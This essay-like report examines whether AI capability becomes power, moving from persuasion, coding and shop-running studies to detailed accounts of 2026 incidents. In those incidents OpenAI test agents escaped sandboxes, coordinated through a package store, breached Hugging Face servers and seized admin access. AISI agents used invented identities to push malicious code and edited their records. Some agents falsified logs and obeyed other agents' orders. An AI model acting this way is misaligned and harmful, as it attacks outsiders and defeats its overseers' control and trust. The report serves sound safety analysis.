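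| Persuaders | Number | Shift beyond control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI's advantage came largely from speed. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants were poor at telling them apart.

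In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

Whether the donors acted against their own interests depends on what those interests include. They ended up poorer, so financially they did. But many people want to help children, and a donor who learns what her money can do may be acting on her own values. The AI was instructed to give concrete facts about the effects of donations, which is closer to ordinary fundraising than to fraud. A clear test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction would use a choice that people would want to undo once they understood it.

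Their prediction about persuasion therefore remains largely untested, though the broader claim that trained people can match AI at persuasion by text now looks false. oliviahelens cites evidence closer to the prediction, including suicides that followed conversations with chatbots. These cases are grave, but they don't show how much the chatbot influenced the person's decision, or how AI compares with a skilled human manipulator.

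The attitude experiments mainly show capability. Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to take part in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, whereas a campaign has to win people's attention first. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

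The donations show that the AI gave its deployers power, on a very small scale. Researchers chose the charity, the instructions and the audience, and the AI moved real money to that charity. Hackenburg and colleagues expect that large companies, campaigns and states could gain influence this way, but so could small charities if the technology became cheap. Even if everyone had equal access to the best systems, the companies that built them could still favor one side by deciding which positions their models would argue for.

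### From code to software that people use

In forecasting and persuasion, the AI's output is close to the final result. In software, there are many more steps between the two. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 people on the code-sharing site GitHub to compare developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. It measured coding activity by the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, which rose by 40 percent with tools that complete a line of code, by 140 percent once developers also had interactive coding agents, and by 180 percent with autonomous agents as well.

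According to MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches, the 180 percent rise in coding led to 50 percent more projects and only 30 percent more releases. The researchers also found a moderate increase in new apps across four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total usage.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the loss to human bottlenecks. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, meaning how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25. A value of 0 would mean that the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. A simplified model, which gives both kinds of effort equal weight, shows what 0.25 implies:

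Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Y is finished output, A is the AI's contribution and H is people's contribution, all starting at 1. The elasticity of 0.25 gives an exponent of (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. If the AI's contribution rises to 2.8 and people's stays the same, output rises by only 24 percent. Even with an unlimited contribution from AI, output would rise by only 26 percent, and people would have to contribute about 59 percent more than before to double it.

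This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that better AI does not remove bottlenecks outside the AI itself. But the calculation assumes people keep doing the same part of the work. If a company let AI review and release code without human approval, the bottleneck could shrink quickly, but people could also become less likely to notice a bad release.

The commits show that AI capabilities are being used. The extra releases show that developers and their employers have gained modest power, since they decide what to publish and own the result. But usage is flat, which is a reason to doubt that they have gained much more influence over the public yet. People have limited time for apps, so a new one may replace another.

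### Agents that do research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published, so the agents could not look up the findings. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, separate credits for experiments and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

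They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and repairing broken computing environments without help. Most of the colleagues the researchers surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. But the agents' judgement was poor. One planned at least 36 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both dropped promising ideas after weak tests on small sets of examples. When AI reviewers criticized their drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of rethinking the research. They also left more than half of their $3,000 budgets unspent.

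A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures. But two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions. Narayanan and Kapoor are among the researchers, so they were partly testing their own view, though the team released the reviews and other records for outsiders to check.

The results show strong engineering capability and weak research judgement. They don't show power, since nothing the agents produced met the standard for publication. They also count somewhat against the idea that the main bottlenecks are external, because the agents had money, computers and time to spare but lacked the ability to use them well. A better model might have that ability, and would then achieve much more with the same resources.

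AI has done better in mathematics, where experts can check a proof step by step. oliviahelens mentions an OpenAI model that disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. Mathematicians can build on a result like this no matter who found it, so it can influence science. But any prestige goes to OpenAI, and the model gains no control over what mathematicians study next.

### Running a shop

In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and the safety-testing company Andon Labs had an AI model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The first model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran it for about a month. It lost money and at one point claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Employees also talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a heavy loss. In this case people persuaded an AI to act against its owner's interest, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about AI persuading people to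 act against their own.

In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the shop made a profit. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* attributes this to newer models, better tools and "more bureaucracy", because without strict guidelines the agents tended to be too friendly and to lack business sense. The agents still made legal errors, and people could still manipulate them.

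Anthropic changed both the models and the rules between phases, so comparing the phases can't show how much each contributed to this improvement. Someone who thinks power comes from ability can credit the newer models, and someone who thinks it comes from institutions can credit the rules.

The shopkeeper had more than a capability, because it could make decisions that gained or lost real money. But Anthropic gave it the shop, the stock and the permission to sell, and could close the business at any time. The profit is therefore evidence of very little power, and that power belonged to the deployer. In Anthropic's later experiment, *Project Deal*, Claude agents bought and sold goods for employees without asking them to approve each deal. The agents had more freedom than the shopkeeper, but they were still bargaining on other people's behalf.

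### Measurements that would decide the dispute

To test the forecasting prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it, researchers would need to compare AI with teams of superforecasters using simple tools, on new geopolitical questions that have no market price to copy. In early 2026, a Metaculus tournament designed to compare bots with the best human forecasters had 173 bots forecasting on 297 questions, so an event of the necessary size is practical. The questions would have to be about future events. *AI forecasting in 2026* explains that tests on past events are unreliable because information about the outcome can leak in.

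Some forecasting questions should also be about what would happen *if* someone took a particular action, because the answers are more useful to someone trying to change the outcome. About a year before Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* appeared, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on such questions. The institute is now working on a new test. If AI became much better than people at answering these questions, its forecasts would be more useful for gaining power than correct predictions of the oil price.

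To test persuasion, researchers could give participants £5 and ask them to rank several ways of spending it. AI systems and experienced salespeople would then try to persuade them to choose the option they had ranked last. A week later, the researchers would explain what had happened and offer to reverse the choice and return the money. The sums would be too small to do harm. If the AI systems persuaded more people than the salespeople did to make choices they later reversed, that would count against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction.

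The software study would be worth repeating with each generation of tools. If releases and usage caught up with coding activity, that would support the view that bottlenecks ease as AI improves. If they stayed far behind even at companies that had removed most human approvals, customers would probably be the limit. Anthropic could separate its two explanations for the shop's profit by running four shops, one for each combination of old or new model, with or without the extra rules.

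None of these tests would show whether an AI system has power of its own, because in each one the AI works towards a goal that someone else set. Some cyber incidents in 2026, in which agents used access nobody had granted, are more direct evidence. Anthropic could run a safer test in a shop by telling the AI shopkeeper to stop selling its most profitable product, then recording whether it obeyed, kept selling the product under another name, or persuaded the staff to change their minds.

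## Whether AI systems gain access that nobody granted

Most estimates of an AI system's power assume that the system has only the access people gave it. Anthropic's AI shopkeeper, for example, could sell only what Anthropic put in the shop. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) were testing went beyond what their operators had allowed. These incidents are direct evidence on whether an AI system can gain access through its capability alone.

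### Power that works like a key

*Intelligence as Privilege Escalation*, a forum essay, describes what it calls "keyholder" power. A billionaire can move money because his bank responds to his password and signature. In fantasy stories, the true king rules because he passes an ancient test that someone set up for his bloodline. Cleverer people around either man may have no such power. Keyholder power can depend on knowledge, but that knowledge is usually as specific as a random password, which nobody could work out by reasoning.

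On this view, intelligence matters because it helps people *escalate* their privileges, a computer security term for gaining rights that a system's owner did not give. A hacker without a password, for example, looks for a flaw that makes the password unnecessary. An unintelligent person who learns the password to a wealthy person's bank account has power but little ability to gain more. A brilliant model in a chat window has no such access yet, but it may be able to gain some, and how much would depend on how well the systems are secured.

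The writer thinks a sufficiently superior intelligence could make sudden, enormous jumps in power, for example by inventing nanotechnology and seizing the surface of the planet. But they doubt that any individual has made such a jump since people began to allocate resources by privilege. People usually need assets to gain more assets, so in most situations power grows roughly in proportion to the power one already has. The comparison with chimpanzees is also of little use here, because there were no keys in the world until humans created them. As people put more of the world behind better locks, gaining access that nobody granted may become harder. The writer suspects that political leaders underrate superintelligence because they know how rare such jumps are among people. They also wonder whether self-taught outsiders, who are common among those who worry about AI, overrate it.

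### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and an accompanying technical report describe what the company had allowed. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, without general internet access or contact with the other agents. It could install software from a package store that OpenAI ran internally. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses for customers to measure what the models could do at their most capable.

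On 8 July, agents began leaving one another messages in the package store, and some used flaws in it to reach the internet. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. They report in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Roughly 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

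The attack began on 10 July, when an agent found 14 passwords or similar credentials belonging to Hugging Face users on the public internet and shared them. Over the next two days, agents combined these with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI says the agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one server to administrator-level access in several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. This fits the essay's claim that power grows from power, since each set of credentials helped the agents find the next.

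The agents were trying to score well on the test. About 200 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and METR says many tasks are impossible by the permitted route. The agents soon worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. But they inferred from the published paper about the test that a grader would also check how they had obtained each flag. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this grader worked. OpenAI had not included that check in its own version, so the agents could have passed by submitting their flags on the first night, and the attack did not improve their scores.

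Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. Its reconstruction, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, including the time the agents spent on other companies' systems before they got in. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had noticed the intrusion with the help of AI and wanted to use AI to analyse the records too. The commercial models it tried first refused, because their safety filters couldn't distinguish a victim studying an attack from an attacker. It instead used an open-weight model on its own computers, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Hugging Face still didn't know whose agents they were.

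### Inside OpenAI's own systems

The agents also gained control of parts of OpenAI's research network. This had started earlier, in May, when an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note in the package store asking whether another agent had it. Others found such notes and replied. OpenAI had given all the agents the same password to the store so that they could install software, so they could exchange notes without exploiting a flaw. By 26 June, agents had become administrators of the store. They kept that access until 5 July, when OpenAI took the store offline after their activity crashed it.

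OpenAI cancelled the agents' credentials, rebuilt the store and restarted the tests on 7 July. Within about a day, new agents had set up another message board. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's computers. Some of the agents active that day ran on a different internal model and had found key material that earlier agents had left behind. An alert the same day led OpenAI to stop the tests. On 20 July, OpenAI connected the tests with the attack on Hugging Face.

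### The British test runs

AISI tested seven models on simulated computer networks, in 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations, in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent.

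One AI agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers, invented several people, and used those identities to press one maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent messages and files directly to people. Another agent left public notes explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found them.

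AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools, so none of this required an escape. The agents exceeded their authority by using that access against outsiders, but they did not get most of the further access they sought. They were trying to solve the exercise. In some runs a faulty prompt had led them to believe that no permitted solution existed, but in others they had everything they needed and went outside the exercise anyway. AISI can't yet say how far the agents understood that the people were real.

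| | Hugging Face | OpenAI's research network | AISI's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access granted | None | A sandbox and a package store | A sandbox and the open internet |
| Access gained | Servers, private data and code, administrator rights | Internet, package store, a computer cluster | Accounts under false names, which later agents reused |
| Apparent aim | To learn how the test was graded | To find missing files and pass tests | To solve the exercise |
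| How long it lasted | About two and a half days | 26 June to 5 July, and at times from 8 to 20 July | 25 to 28 July |
| Who ended it | Hugging Face | OpenAI | AISI, within an hour of its alert |

### What happened when people pushed back

The agents show that capable AI systems can gain access nobody granted them. To take control, the agents would also have to keep that access when people tried to revoke it, and the conflict test for attributing power assesses this ability.

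The agents at Hugging Face didn't manage this, and the few whose reactions METR describes hardly tried. Most of the agents, including all the main coordinators, had stopped running early on 12 July. METR thinks some outside process probably ended them, but doesn't know which one. When Hugging Face cancelled the remaining agents' keys the next day, one agent considered making a new key and decided to wait. Another attributed the errors to overload or maintenance. A third posted on the message board that its key no longer worked.

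The message board returned on 8 July because OpenAI had trained the internal model during the weeks when the first board existed, and new copies of the model looked for the same thing again. The return looks more like resistance, since OpenAI had removed the first board only days before, but no agent had survived the shutdown. The leftover keys of 19 July had a similar effect. In both cases, what the removed agents had learned or found remained, so a later group could start from there without any single agent wanting to survive.

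The agent in AISI's tests gave the clearest example of an AI system opposing a person. When someone questioned its code in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It was still trying to solve the exercise, and it failed, but it treated a human refusal as an obstacle to get around. AISI admits that in several cases the agent nearly succeeded, and that an alert person stopped it rather than a technical barrier.

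Some of OpenAI's agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. In about 7 percent of the transcripts it studied, METR found that agents had successfully tested this on a small scale. The agents' stated reasoning was always about fooling the automatic grader, but the same skill would be useful against human investigators. METR acknowledges that it could have missed subtler cases.

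### Whether the agents wanted power for more than the test

Almost everything the agents did was in some way an attempt to complete their tests, as they understood them. An employee of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and explored rather cautiously. Schneier, a security expert, calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). The phrase suggests a wish granted in a way nobody wanted.

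OpenAI reports that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting access, information and credentials because these might be useful to what they called the "swarm" or "collective". This is close to what the instrumental convergence thesis predicts, except that some of these agents risked failing their own tests to help the others. For example, agents near the end of their budgets set traps to find out how the grader worked. The traps would report after those agents had shut down, when they could no longer benefit.

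The agents also gave one another a kind of authority. Some assigned work, and others obeyed instructions to hold or go ahead. METR estimates that one coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. After a case of mistaken identity, agents began to sign important messages cryptographically. One agent stopped because it thought it shouldn't harm real systems. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first resumed as if someone entitled to approve the attack had done so.

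This matters for the view that power comes from authority and trust, because hundreds of agents got things done by treating these orders as valid even though no person or institution recognized them. METR believes the group achieved results that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved alone, as we would expect from the cultural explanation of human power. The group was also clumsy, and agents overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause. Some agents refused to join, calling the attack unethical, and a few took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data. A takeover that depended on hundreds of copies would have to deal with dissenters like these.

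Much of this evidence is less reliable than its detail suggests. The transcripts were so long that METR had to use AI agents to read most of them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that the agents had misled it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also points out that OpenAI limited the dates the investigators examined. The events of 19 July, when agents gained administrator access to their own developer's computers, fell outside that period. Outsiders depend mainly on OpenAI's account of those events, which the security firm CrowdStrike helped to check.

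### Early instances or failures of configuration

One reading is that these were small, early instances of the step from capability to power. The agents found flaws that the systems' owners didn't know about, used limited access to gain much more, and in some cases recognized that they were acting without authorization. OpenAI itself calls the incident a "warning shot" about loss of control. One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

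The other reading is that organizations held the power throughout and used it carelessly. OpenAI gave hacking tasks, some of them impossible, to a model it had trained to persist and collaborate, and it turned off protections that might have stopped the attack. It later found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. OpenAI's monitoring system, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but nobody had switched it on for these tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company also missed several warnings. One came on 27 June, when staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and its message board but decided they didn't need to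 stop it.

The configuration reading explains a good deal, particularly why the agents had the opportunity, but it explains less well why they were able to use it. AISI says that open internet access had seemed an acceptable risk with earlier models, and that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. If so, the settings became a mistake partly because the models had improved. This isn't certain, since AISI is still checking whether earlier models did similar things unnoticed.

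The organizations' power over the agents was also limited. OpenAI could shut its agents down, and it contained them quickly once it knew what they were doing. But from 8 to 19 July it didn't know, so its ability to stop them was of little use. Hugging Face had even less power over the agents. It had never deployed them and couldn't switch them off, so it could only secure its own systems.

The power the agents gained was narrow as well as brief. They could read private data and run programs on other people's machines, but the reports describe no income, no legal standing and no lasting hold on anything that people couldn't rebuild. This is evidence for the third step of the takeover argument, that capable systems can gain power. It partly supports the fourth, because the agents sought access their developers didn't intend them to have. It barely supports the fifth, because people reversed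 the result within days of noticing it.

### How the organizations assigned responsibility

Everyone involved held organizations, not the AI systems, responsible for the incident. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was behind it, and apologized to its users. OpenAI wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and accepted that weaknesses in its handling of early warnings had contributed. It locked away the internal model's weights and reported the flaws to the package store's maker. It also paused one kind of training on models meant for release, and was still holding back its largest planned training run when it published its report on 26 August.

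AISI, a government body that tests other organizations' models, reported that its own design choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree". It notified GitHub, which hosted the software project, and arranged for METR to review the case. AISI believes good containment shouldn't depend on a model refraining from testing its boundaries. Its staff must now justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default.

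OpenAI's new rules are meant to settle in advance who can stop a run. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company eventually wants shutdown to be fully automatic in severe cases. Software would act faster than any person, but this would leave it with one more decision, and agents like these might learn to study the shutdown software as closely as they studied the grader.

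### What would favour either reading

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators of future incidents to find out whether agents would have gone further in other circumstances, and to trace the behaviour to particular training runs if they can. The view that these were correctable mistakes would be stronger if a developer could show which training had taught the behaviour and then eliminate that behaviour, and weaker if the behaviour returned in model after model despite such efforts.

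Ordinary use will also provide evidence. If the configuration reading is right, such incidents will become rare once organizations isolate their tests, turn on monitoring and stop setting impossible tasks, even as models improve. If agents with full safeguards and solvable tasks still took access that nobody granted, the cause would have to lie more in the systems themselves.

Researchers could also test directly what the July incidents left unclear. They could give an agent a solvable task on a closed network that contains a few forgotten passwords it doesn't need, and see whether it collects them. Halfway through, they could cancel a password the agent was using and tell it why. When it finished, they could tell it to give up all its remaining access. If the agent ignored the spare passwords, accepted the cancellation and gave up its access, that would support the view that the July agents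 were only trying to get a good score. If it hid a password in case it needed it later, it would be doing, on a small scale, what a takeover requires.
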